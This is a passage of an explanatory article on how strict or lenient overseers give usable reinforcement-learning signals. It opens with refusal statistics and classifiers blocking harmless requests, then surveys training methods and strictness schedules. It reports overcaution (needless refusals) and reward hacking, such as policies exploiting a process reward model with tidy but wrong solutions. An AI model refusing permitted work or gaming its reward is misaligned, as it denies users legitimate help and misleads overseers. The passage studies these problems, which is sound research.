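| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For every model, the system prompt reduced harmful answers and increased needless refusals, as a stricter standard would. If 5% of 10,000 sensitive requests were harmful and Fable 5.1 made errors at the same rates as in the tests, the system prompt would prevent about 24 harmful answers and cause about 32 needless refusals.

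On claude.ai, the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 looks more like better judgement, because needless refusals fell from 0.59% to 0.34% while the rate of harmful answers stayed almost the same. On the API, Fable 5 already refused almost no harmless requests, and Fable 5.1 gave more harmful answers.

Many of those answers were partial. In one, the model declined to name an injection dose for a drug but described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades this test conservatively, so it counted many such answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use. Whether such an answer is a safety failure or good harm reduction depends on the overseer's policy.

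Differences in grading standards and prompts are reasons not to compare failure rates between companies. In a new test of longer conversations about influence operations, Anthropic counts partial help towards a harmful goal as harmful, even if the model stops before completing the request. OpenAI's 2025 policy allows general information about some illicit activities, so the same response could pass one company's test and fail the other's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes deliberately challenging prompts in its tests of safe completions, and a failure rate on such prompts would overstate failures in everyday use.

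The rates in Anthropic's table also leave out its production safeguards, such as separate classifiers that can block a request regardless of how the model would have answered. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed blocked requests to a less capable model. The company had tuned the classifiers conservatively and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce these mistakes. It still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A product can therefore block harmless requests even if its model almost never refuses them in tests.

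Classifiers can also hide the fact that a model refuses too little. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that rarely refused requests on a test about evading biosecurity screening when its biological classifiers were switched off. With the full production safeguards, every variant refused the task. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that test. However, a test of harmful requests can't show whether the update also made the model refuse harmless questions about biosecurity.

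## Can an overseer keep its standard and still give a usable signal?

Developers have no good reason to make a mathematics checker accept wrong answers just because the policy is weak. They can keep its standard and instead change the prompts the policy trains on, the skills the policy starts with, or how much the checker reports besides pass or fail.

### Choosing the prompts

The simplest remedy is to discard groups in which every attempt gets the same score. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls this dynamic sampling. The algorithm makes 16 attempts at each prompt, drops the prompts whose attempts all passed or all failed, and draws new prompts until the batch is full. It then updates the policy.

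Dropping groups that have no gradient keeps the number of useful prompts in each batch constant, which makes the updates less noisy, but the policy still learns nothing about the dropped prompts. The developers trained Qwen2.5-32B and added their changes to GRPO one at a time. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 42 with the other changes and then to 50 with dynamic sampling. Each update needed more attempts, but the policy needed fewer updates, so training took about as long as before.

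The extra sampling can take much more computation. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that early in training, every attempt failed in nearly 45% of groups of 16, and that this still happened in about 35% of groups at the end. At those rates, filling a batch takes at least 1.8 and 1.5 times as many attempts, respectively. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling used much more computation without improving accuracy. However, the paper describes removing the correct answers from a group, while DAPO drops whole groups, so it may not have tested DAPO's method.

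Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, try to avoid the wasted attempts by predicting which prompts will be useful. Their method, DEPO, works like this:

1. For the first 100 updates, the policy trains with ordinary GRPO. A small language model, the estimator, learns to predict the policy's pass rate from the text of each question.
2. After that, the estimator reads each candidate question before the policy attempts it.
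3. The algorithm keeps only questions with a predicted pass rate between 20% and 80%.
4. The policy makes eight attempts at each remaining question, and GRPO updates it as usual.
5. The estimator trains on the new results, so its predictions follow the policy as it improves.

They tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 1,000 updates per run:

| Method | Average accuracy on five tests | GPU-hours |
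|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9% | 528 |
| DAPO | 39.8% | 905 |
| DEPO | 39.4% | 530 |
| DEPO with DAPO's other changes | 40.3% | 530 |

DEPO therefore used 41% less computing time than DAPO for almost the same accuracy. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it beat GRPO by only 0.3 to 1.5 points, depending on the training data. It helped least when most questions were already at about the right level.

The filter also discards some useful questions. At a pass rate of 10%, 57% of groups of eight still contain at least one success. Bay and Yearick's formula gives an average update multiplier of 0.21 for such a question, compared with 0.46 at a pass rate of 50%, so the model still learns a fair amount from it. Zhao and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they filtered too aggressively.

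Both filters favour questions of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) instead varies the number of attempts, so that hard prompts can get more. This can take a lot of computation, since a prompt with a 1% pass rate needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

Using more prompts can sometimes give a usable signal without changing the standard. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the model learned nothing from GRPO on 30 safety prompts but did learn from 1,000. The larger set probably contained more prompts with mixed results, which may explain the difference, but the researchers didn't record how many groups had uniform results.

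### Starting from a better policy

A policy already trained on worked solutions will pass more often from the start. This probably explains why supervised training shortened the early plateau when Patel and colleagues trained OLMo-2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

In the perceptron model, supervised training corrects each decision separately, so the student can learn before it gets a whole episode right. If an episode has 12 decisions that must all be correct, raising the student's accuracy on each decision from 50% to 80% increases its pass rate from one in 4,096 to about one in 15.

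Supervised training needs worked solutions, which somebody has to produce and which may contain mistakes. In one version of the model, if 20% of the labels are wrong, supervised training alone levels off at an error rate of about 30%, even with unlimited pretraining data. Reinforcement learning with a reliable checker doesn't have this limit. In the calculations, the best plan used both methods and shifted computation towards reinforcement learning as the labels got worse. The calculations didn't account for what it takes to obtain the solutions.

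### Giving the policy hints

Hints can help a policy solve a single hard problem. *P²O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a problem as hard if at most one of six attempts passes. After each epoch, a language model reads failed attempts and the checker's feedback, then writes better instructions. A search keeps the instructions that help the policy solve different hard problems. In the next epoch, the policy attempts the hard problems with these instructions added.

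The policy won't have the instructions when people use it, so the update leaves them out. If x is the original problem and ỹ is a solution the policy wrote with the hint, the update follows

A(x, ỹ) · ∇ log π(ỹ | x)

This makes a successful solution more likely in response to the problem alone. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of 5,000 problems and measured its average accuracy on six mathematics tests:

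| Method | DeepMath problems | DeepScaler problems |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 6 attempts | 54.8% | 60.5% |
| GRPO, 8 attempts | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| GRPO, 12 attempts | 54.7% | 57.0% |
| DAPO | 51.6% | 58.8% |
| P²O, 6 attempts | 63.0% | 64.7% |

The search for hints used about two extra attempts per problem, so the run with eight attempts is the fair comparison. Extra attempts without hints didn't help, and neither did DAPO's method of discarding uniform groups.

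Leaving the hint out of the update was essential. In a variant that kept it in, accuracy on the DeepScaler version fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, below plain GRPO. The model had apparently learned to rely on instructions it no longer had during the test.

But leaving the hint out can also make the training updates unstable, because some words that are likely with the hint are extremely unlikely without it. One run collapsed late in training. The full method ignores words whose probability changes too much, which consistently helped the larger of the two models but made little difference on average to the smaller one.

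Hints from a stronger model, Kimi-K2, were less useful for training than hints from the policy's own starting version. On DeepMath, Kimi-K2's hints led to more solved problems during the search, but the trained policy reached 58.5% accuracy instead of 63.0%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the policy learns more easily from its own style of reasoning, much as the peg-pushing robot learned more from a teacher it could imitate.

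### Partial credit

A checker can also score progress towards the answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, break each hard problem into m smaller questions with answers that a program can check. The policy sees the questions but not their answers, and its reward is

R = β · (number of sub-answers correct before the first mistake) / m + (1 − β) · F

F is 1 if all the sub-answers and the final answer are correct, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set β to 0.5. Suppose a problem has four sub-questions, and four attempts get 0, 1, 2 and 4 of them right but all miss the final answer. They score 0, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and GRPO gives them advantages of −1.18, −0.51, +0.17 and +1.52. If the checker looked only at the final answer, all four would get an advantage of zero.

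This reward is stricter than the original in one way. A correct final answer gets no reward if the first sub-answer is wrong, which discourages lucky guesses.

The method uses sub-questions only when fewer than half of the ordinary attempts pass. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.9% accuracy on four tests when trained with this method, compared with 55.8% when trained with GRPO. Liu and colleagues had to write and check the sub-questions in advance, and the policy had to attempt each hard problem first without them and then with them.

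Partial credit can also give a worse policy a higher reward. A policy that solves a problem completely 40% of the time and otherwise gets nothing right has an average reward of 0.4. Another policy that always answers the sub-questions correctly but never gets the final answer averages 0.5. A perfect policy would still score highest, but training may not reach it.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

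Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They were partly responding to an experiment in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalized for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start.

Their solution is called potential-based shaping. The developer picks a function Φ, the potential, that estimates how promising each state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it gets an extra reward of

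F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and pays it back when it returns, so riding in circles earns nothing.

The best policy stays the same because nearly all the terms cancel. Each state's potential comes in with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards add up to

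γᵀ · Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

where T is the number of steps. If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(starting state) is left, and no choice the agent makes can change that. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. This holds even if Φ is a terrible estimate, although a bad Φ can slow learning down. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of extra reward based on state changes can alter the best policy in some environments.

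For example, let Φ be the estimated chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, with γ = 1. The estimate starts at 0.02. The policy finds a good approach, which raises the estimate to 0.10, then makes an error that lowers it to 0.01, and finally fails. The extra rewards are +0.08, −0.09 and −0.01. They sum to −0.02, but the first one still identifies the good step.

This cancellation also limits how much shaping can help with language models. GRPO normally gives each attempt a single score. If that score includes the sum of the shaping rewards, every attempt at the same prompt gets the same extra amount, and subtracting the group's mean removes it, so a group in which every attempt fails still gives no signal. To benefit from shaping, the algorithm has to assign credit to individual steps.

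### Scoring individual steps

Failed solutions can contain many correct steps. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge the steps in solutions from a GRPO-trained model. It judged 51.5% of the steps in failed solutions to be correct and 6.6% of the steps in successful solutions to be wrong. GRPO gives every step in a solution the same advantage, so when a group contains both failed and successful solutions, it discourages the correct steps in the failed ones and reinforces the wrong steps in the successful ones.

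A process reward model is a network trained to score each step of a solution. Agrawal and colleagues use one in VeriGate, but only when the checker fails every attempt at a problem. If some attempts pass and others fail, the method is ordinary GRPO. When every attempt fails, each step gets credit for its own score and the scores of all later steps, and the algorithm compares these totals across the group of attempts.

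They also tested the step scores without the checker, and a cruder method that multiplied an answer's step scores together. These are the average accuracies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics tests:

| How the step scores are used | On every problem | Only in all-fail groups |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied into one score per answer | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% (VeriGate) |

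Plain GRPO reached 24.8%. Restricting the step scores to all-fail groups mattered more than how the algorithm combined them. VeriGate improved on GRPO by 3.0 points for this model and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. About 70% of the smaller model's gain came from a single test.

The step scores give the policy a new target to exploit. One policy trained only on the multiplied scores wrote tidy, step-by-step solutions with basic errors in them. The process reward model used in its training gave these solutions an average score of 0.51, while a different process reward model gave them 0.03. VeriGate's solutions scored 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. The second reward model therefore rated VeriGate's solutions higher, but both policies got fewer than 2% of the answers right in this comparison.

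VeriGate doesn't remove the risk completely. Process reward models are less reliable on harder problems, which is where VeriGate relies on them. Because VeriGate adds up step scores, it could also encourage padding. The first step of a three-step solution gets a total of 2.7 if each step scores 0.9, while the first step of a solution with six mediocre steps gets 3.0 if each scores 0.5.

*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) ranks failed attempts by how closely they match a "correctness direction" inside the model, instead of using a separate process reward model. This ranking also gives a signal when every attempt fails, but a policy might learn to match the direction without getting better at the task.

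### Giving reasons with the verdict

A strict overseer that explains its verdicts can give more information than a milder one that doesn't. A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit on average, and it reaches that maximum only when both results are equally likely. If the policy passes 1% of the time, a verdict carries 0.08 bits on average, because it is almost always "fail". A milder overseer that passes half of the attempts gives a full bit. But if the strict overseer fails a 20-step solution and also identifies the first wrong step, the location alone adds log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, assuming every step was equally likely to be the wrong one. An explanation of how to fix the step would add more.

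The policy gradient works with numerical scores, so it can't use an explanation directly. P²O therefore turns written feedback into hints. Self-distillation instead gives a copy of the policy extra information and trains the policy to match the copy's predictions.

In I-SDPO, Zhang and colleagues use self-distillation only for all-fail groups. The teacher is a slowly updated average of past versions of the policy, and its input includes the correct solution. It predicts the next token at each point in the policy's failed attempt. Training then moves the policy's predictions toward the teacher's, so the policy gets feedback on every token instead of only a single "fail" from the checker.

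The method raised average accuracy on science questions in four subjects from 56.7% with GRPO to 70.3%. It also did better than using self-distillation all the time. Part of its advantage over GRPO is that the teacher is given the correct solution, which GRPO uses only for scoring.

The price is bias, because the teacher can prefer one style of solution when others are just as good, and it shares many of the policy's own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect with a simple model. If the teacher's ideal policy differs from the truly best one by b, and self-distillation has a weight of λ relative to the reward, training ends up away from the best policy by

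b · λ / (1 + λ)

The policy moves halfway towards the teacher with equal weights (λ = 1), but only 9% of the way with λ = 0.1. I-SDPO reduces the weight automatically, since all-fail groups become rarer as the policy improves.

Feedback from a teacher can also be too negative to help. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) found that when a student failed every attempt at a problem, the teacher's feedback mostly made the student's own words less likely without guiding it towards a solution. The paper's method adds correct solutions written by the teacher, so the student also has something to imitate. This requires a teacher that can solve the problem, and the student may still struggle to copy a solution far beyond its own abilities.

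### Learning from failures alone

Some models can learn a lot from failures without any explanation. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems. One version learned only from its wrong answers, which scored −1, and another learned only from its correct answers. The table shows how often a model solved a problem in one attempt, and how often at least one of 256 attempts succeeded:

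| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Learning only from failures worked almost as well as GRPO for a single attempt and kept the model's answers more varied. Learning from both successes and failures, but giving successes a tenth of the usual weight, worked slightly better, with 76.6% and 96.7% on MATH. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the differences in the last column amount to one to three problems.

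Suppose a model's probabilities for the next token are 0.6 for "6", 0.3 for "7" and 0.1 for "2". It writes "6", and the answer is wrong. Training lowers the raw score of "6" in proportion to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It raises "7" in proportion to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and "2" in proportion to 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The alternatives that already had the highest probabilities gain the most. If the correct token had a probability of 0.001, it would gain almost nothing.

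Training on failures can help a model that already has some chance of producing a good answer, but it can't introduce a solution the model would never produce. The probabilities of passing and failing add up to 1, so making failure less likely is the same as making success more likely. If no possible output passes, the updates average out to zero. Zhu and colleagues' model solved 63% of the MATH test problems before training, so their experiment doesn't show that training on failures works when almost every attempt fails.

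Whether a strict overseer gives a usable signal also depends on the algorithm. Zhu and colleagues used the score of −1 directly, so even a group in which every attempt failed changed the policy. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes a version based on GRPO that learns only from attempts that score below their group's mean, so it needs at least one success in the group.

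Using the raw score can do harm when the checker makes mistakes. If the answer key is wrong and the checker rejects a group of eight correct answers, GRPO gets no training signal from the group, but an algorithm that learns from the raw score of −1 makes all eight answers less likely.

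## Does it help to begin leniently and tighten the standard?

Most of the remedies above leave the standard unchanged. A developer can also start with a lenient standard and tighten it as the policy improves, hoping to combine the faster early progress of a lenient rule with the better final results of a strict one.

Christiano discusses this as part of the reward engineering problem. If an agent has to write an email, almost every string of characters it could produce is nonsense, and an honest overseer will score nearly all of them equally badly. The usual fix is to reward something easier first. Christiano considers this idea important but objects to treating it as a change of reward. He would leave the true reward alone and use the easier one as a hint that helps the algorithm find good behaviour. Early in training the algorithm can mostly follow the hint, and it should then move gradually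 towards the true reward. If w is the weight on the true reward, one simple version is

R = (1 − w) · R_hint + w · R_true

with w rising from 0 to 1. On this view, partial credit and reward shaping are hints, and so are demonstrations of good behaviour.

A schedule that starts leniently and tightens should be judged by the policy's score under the final standard, so the fair comparison is with a policy trained under that standard from the start.

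A strictness schedule raises the standard for the same tasks, unlike a task curriculum, which makes the tasks harder under a fixed standard. In *Step-by-Step Mastery*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a task curriculum to train language models, first on instructions with one to three requirements, such as a style or a setting, and then on instructions with four or five. Their judge always scored how well a response followed the whole instruction. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists several other task curricula, including E2H Reasoner, which moves from easy to hard reasoning problems, and Goldilocks RL, which matches the difficulty to the model's current ability. Evidence for these methods doesn't automatically support strictness schedules, because a task curriculum never has to reward an answer that the final standard would reject.

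### When should the standard rise?

In the earlier task with ten decisions, the lenient rule required at least eight to be right and the strict rule required all ten. When the policy got each decision right 6/7 of the time, a decision mattered as much under the lenient rule as under the strict one. At that point, 84% of attempts pass the lenient rule and 21% would pass the strict one. Among groups of eight attempts, 24% give no signal under the lenient rule and 15% would give none under the strict one. An overseer could therefore switch to the strict rule when the lenient pass rate reaches about 84%.

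A switch at a fixed step would come at this moment only by luck. If the policy still gets each decision right only 70% of the time, 80% of its groups will fail completely under the strict rule. If the switch comes only after the policy reaches 95%, the lenient rule will already give no signal in 91% of groups. A single switch also may not suit every prompt, because a policy may be ready for the strict rule on one prompt and far from ready on another. Developers have therefore tried schedules based on training time, schedules based on the policy's overall performance, and schedules that set a separate standard for each problem.

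The best comparisons of these schedules concern answer length. Reasoning models often write far more than necessary, and developers want correct answers in fewer tokens.

### A token budget that shrinks by the clock

Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, gave a model a generous token budget and cut it at regular intervals. The budget at training step t is

B(t) = max(1, B₀ · γ^⌊t/T⌋)

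where B₀ is the starting budget, γ is the factor for each cut, T is the number of steps between cuts, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. They started at 256 tokens and multiplied the budget by about 0.7 every 150 steps, which gives 256, 179, 125 and finally 87 tokens.

The model earned separate rewards for a correct answer, the right format and length. The length reward rose steadily up to the budget, then fell, reaching zero at twice the budget. A 200-token answer earned 0.78 of the maximum length reward at first, then 0.88, 0.40 and 0 as the budget shrank.

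The control run also used Qwen2.5-7B, with a fixed budget of 87 tokens, so both runs ended at the same standard. SVAMP and GSM+ in the table are sets of altered school math problems.

| Training problems | Test | Fixed budget | Shrinking budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| GSM8K | SVAMP | 77.7% | 85.0% |
| GSM8K | GSM+ | 62.8% | 67.6% |
| MATH-500 | MATH-500 | 38.8% | 43.4% |

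On GSM8K, both trained models wrote answers of just under 90 tokens, compared with 258 before training. Accuracy started at 83.6% and fell slightly with the fixed budget but rose with the shrinking one.

All-fail groups can't be the whole explanation, because even the fixed-budget run rewarded correct answers of any length. But it gave no length reward above 174 tokens, and the untrained model usually wrote more than that, so the signal about length must have come mainly from the model's unusually short attempts. The prompt also included the current budget, so the task changed a little along with the standard.

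The path to the final budget made a large difference. These models all trained on GSM8K and went from 256 tokens to 87:

| Schedule | Average accuracy on five tests | Average length | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut, halfway through | 52.4% | 248 | 9.8% |
| Three cuts by a constant factor | 57.9% | 135 | 37.4% |
| Seven cuts by a constant factor | 57.9% | 115 | 38.4% |
| About three cuts of equal size | 60.0% | 140 | 42.8% |

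The model with a single late cut did well on the easier tests, scoring 88.0% on SVAMP, but it used 167 tokens there, so it hadn't really adapted to the new limit. On MATH-500, its answers averaged 336 tokens and few were correct. A badly timed schedule can therefore do worse than no schedule. Cuts of equal size worked best on average, perhaps because cutting by a constant factor removes the most tokens at the start, when the model still needs them.

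### A budget that follows the policy

Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, studied a harsher rule, in which an attempt earns nothing unless it succeeds and also stays within a cost budget. The cost could be tokens, energy or steps onto dangerous ground. Let V(α) be the policy's average reward under a budget of α, and let α* be the final budget. Their method sets the training budget to

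the α closest to α* for which V(α) ≥ min(β, V(∞))

where V(∞) is the average reward with no budget at all. They set β to 0.5. The overseer therefore chooses the strictest budget under which the policy still succeeds about half of the time. If the policy can't do that even without a budget, the overseer uses the strictest budget that costs it no successes.

The method needs no additional attempts, because it works from a record of the last ten or so at each problem. Suppose the final budget for a problem is 14 tokens. A budget gives an average reward of 0.5 if at least five of the last ten attempts are correct and short enough, so the budget is the length of the fifth-shortest correct answer, or 14 if that is larger:

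| Stage | Lengths of the correct answers among the last ten | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 60, 75, 90, 110, 120, 130, 150 | 120 |
| Middle | 22, 30, 34, 41, 48, 60, 75, 80 | 48 |
| Setback | 20, 25, 31, 50 | 50 |
| Late | 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 19 | 14 |

Every early attempt would have failed under the final budget. When half of the attempts pass, fewer than 1% of groups of eight have identical scores. In the third row, the policy has only four correct answers, so the overseer counts all of them and the budget rises slightly.

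Tzannetos and colleagues prove that this kind of schedule can greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. In their example, an agent walks down a tree, turning left or right at each of H levels. Only the leftmost path meets the final budget, and costs rise steadily from left to right. An agent that turns at random finds the leftmost path once in 2^H attempts on average, so with a fixed budget it needs about that many before it learns anything. With the schedule, every path in the left half of the tree meets the first budget, so the agent learns to turn left at the top. The left half of those paths meets the next budget, and so on. The total number of attempts grows only as H³.

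The saving grows quickly with depth. With a 5% allowed chance of failure in the formula, the schedule needs about 2,750 attempts at 12 levels, compared with 4,096 for the fixed budget. At 20 levels, it needs about 12,400, compared with about a million. The theorem then guarantees only that the agent finds the right path about 13% of the time, but that is a high enough rate for the strict rule to take over.

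The example also favours schedules, because the path that meets the strictest budget begins with the same turns as the paths that meet the looser ones. If most of the paths that met only the looser budgets lay on the right, a lenient budget would teach the agent to turn the wrong way. Shang and colleagues' mediocre output, described earlier, is a trap of this kind.

The researchers then trained two language models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and MetaMath-Llemma-7B, to answer within 10–35% of the length of their original responses. This experiment compares all three kinds of schedule. The figures are the shares of problems that the final models solved within the strict budget, averaged over three runs:

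| Budget during training | SVAMP, Qwen | SVAMP, MetaMath | GSM8K, Qwen | GSM8K, MetaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the final level | 59% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shrinks by the clock | 55% | 48% | 20% | 10% |
| Follows overall performance | 63% | 62% | 48% | 46% |
| Follows performance on each problem | 74% | 63% | 60% | 53% |
| None, but longer answers earn less | 69% | 54% | 50% | 47% |

With the fixed strict budget, the models learned nothing in three of the four settings. In the fourth, Qwen was still at 0% after 100,000 attempts, a long plateau much like the RL perceptron's, but reached 59% by 250,000. It ended slightly above the model whose budget shrank on a fixed schedule.

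The researchers tried several clock schedules, and the table shows the most competitive one. A faster one scored 0% in three settings. The poor results may have as much to do with using the same schedule for every problem as with the clock itself, because each problem had its own final budget. The researchers found that clock schedules trained simpler agents well when all tasks shared one target.

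The method in the last row of the table has no schedule and gives correct answers a lower reward when they are longer. It came within 5 to 10 points of the best schedule in every setting, and with Qwen on GSM8K it was ahead halfway through training, at 52% to 43%. Much of the schedules' advantage over the fixed budget may therefore come from scores that distinguish long answers from slightly shorter ones, and a schedule is only one way to provide such scores. However, the length penalty needs tuning for each kind of task, and a weaker version did worse in three of the four settings.

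The order of the budgets mattered, since models that trained with randomly chosen budgets ended between 0% and 6%.

No schedule recovered all the accuracy lost under the strict standard. In one test on SVAMP, Qwen solved 91% of problems after training with no budget, using about 120 tokens. With the best schedule it solved 74% using 3 tokens, and with the fixed budget it solved 61% using 5. The schedule recovered 13 of the 30 percentage points lost with the fixed budget.

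### A limit set by the model's own record

Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, let the model set its own limit for each problem. The algorithm remembers ℓ*, the length of the shortest correct answer the model has ever given to that problem. The rewards are then:

- 1 for a correct answer no longer than 1.1 · ℓ*
- 0.5 for a longer correct answer
- 0 for a wrong answer

Suppose the record for a problem is 2,000 tokens, so the limit is 2,200. A correct answer of 2,100 tokens scores 1, and correct answers of 2,600 and 4,000 tokens both score 0.5. If the model later solves the problem in 1,000 tokens, the limit drops to 1,100 and a correct 2,100-token answer then scores 0.5. The limit tightens only after the model has solved the problem in fewer tokens, so nobody has to plan the schedule.

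The algorithm also changes the advantage. It divides each score's distance from the mean by the number of correct attempts instead of the standard deviation, so easy problems influence the model less than hard ones.

With these changes, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 66% fewer tokens on average over five mathematics tests, and its accuracy rose by 4.5% in relative terms. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 77% and 5.3%. Both comparisons are with the models before training, so they don't show how much the moving limit contributed. Bian and colleagues leave a comparison with DAPO at equal compute to future work. A rival method, Laser, raised the smaller model's accuracy slightly more, by 4.8%, but saved only 42% of the tokens.

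Their most useful experiment varies the reward for correct answers that are too long:

| Reward for a long correct answer | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Tokens per answer, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 43.6% | 314 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 70.4% | 651 |
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 82.2% | 1,417 |
| 0.7 | 35.8% | 84.8% | 2,343 |
| Before training | 27.9% | 81.0% | 4,636 |

In the top row, a long correct answer scores the same as a wrong one, and the model learned to write very short answers that were mostly wrong. So a standard can be too strict even when it rises in step with the model's own results.

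The record may be part of the problem. It is a minimum that never rises, so one lucky guess with almost no reasoning can set a limit the model can't meet reliably. The method of Tzannetos and colleagues is safer in this respect because it looks for a budget the policy meets about half the time and relaxes that budget after a setback.

### Adding criteria one at a time

An overseer can also become stricter by checking more things. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge started with one criterion and gained another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carried half the total weight, and the older ones shared the rest.

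They chose the interval by training models on one criterion at a time. The models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

The judge either scored each story or compared stories in pairs. The first result column shows how often another model, GPT-5.2, preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's. The second is a score from a separate writing benchmark.

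| Judging method | Criteria | FictionBench win rate | LechMazur score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | All from the start | 57.5% | 80.3 |
| Scores | Added gradually | 55.7% | 79.6 |
| Pairs | All from the start | 69.6% | 82.0 |
| Pairs | Added gradually | 73.9% | 80.9 |

When the judge gave scores, using all the criteria from the start worked as well as adding them gradually. When it compared pairs, adding them gradually helped on one benchmark but not the other. Switching from scores to pairs changed the win rate more than the schedule did.

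The schedule looked much better on HealthBench, a test of conversations about health. When trained with scores, the model improved by 8.3% with all the criteria at once and by 13.4% when the judge added them gradually. Motwani and colleagues point out that health criteria are easier to check than literary ones.

It isn't clear that the gains come from starting with an easy standard. Three random orders of the criteria gave win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, at least as good as the original order. Randomly leaving out criteria during training, with no schedule, raised the win rate with scores from 57.5% to 65.7%. A changing standard may simply be harder to exploit than a fixed one. The different orders also ended with different standards, because the last criterion added kept half of the weight.

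Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RuCL*, used performance to decide when to tighten. Their model answered questions about images, and a judge checked some easy criteria, such as whether the model had found the relevant part of the picture, and some hard ones, such as whether its reasoning held together. The reward was

R = 0.7 · (correct answer) + 0.3 · [ (1 − λ) · easy + λ · hard ]

where λ stayed at 0 until the average score on the easy criteria had been at least 0.9 for 20 steps in a row. It then rose to its maximum. If a response is correct and meets all the easy criteria but none of the hard ones, it scores 1 at first and 0.85 once λ reaches 0.5.

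The model averaged 60.1% on seven tests, compared with 57.6% when all the criteria had equal weight throughout and 57.1% with no criteria beyond the correct answer. But the gain depended on how the schedule was set. The average was 58.4% when λ rose in a straight line instead of an S-shaped curve. It was 57.8%, barely better than with equal weights, when the trigger needed only 10 good steps instead of 20.

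### Discriminators that grow stronger

GAN researchers have tried a similar idea by making the judge stronger during training. *Improved Training with Curriculum GANs* (2018) gradually increases the discriminator's capacity, so it gets better at spotting fakes, while the real images stay equally hard. This is meant to give the generator progressively harder tests and avoid the instability of training it against a strong discriminator from the start.

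*Improving GANs with A Dynamic Discriminator* (2022) sets up a fair comparison of this kind, because its discriminator ends with the same capacity as an ordinary one. It starts at half the standard size and grows steadily to full size. The paper also proposes shrinking the discriminator in cases where a full-sized one would memorize the training images, so a rising schedule is not always the right choice even for GANs. Shrinking every layer, however, made training unstable.

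*On-line Adaptative Curriculum Learning for GANs* (2018) uses several discriminators of different strengths at the same time. In one experiment, the strong discriminator had learned to recognize every cluster of real data before the generator could produce them all, but its gradient didn't lead the generator to the missing clusters. The generator learned those from the gradients of the weak and intermediate discriminators.

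### How much of the evidence concerns safety?

Very little evidence addresses this question. The closest direct comparison is an experiment by Tzannetos and colleagues in a simple grid world, where an agent has to reach a green square without ever stepping on lava. Their method allows some lava early in training, then tightens the limit to zero. In ten runs, this worked better on average than enforcing the zero limit from the start.

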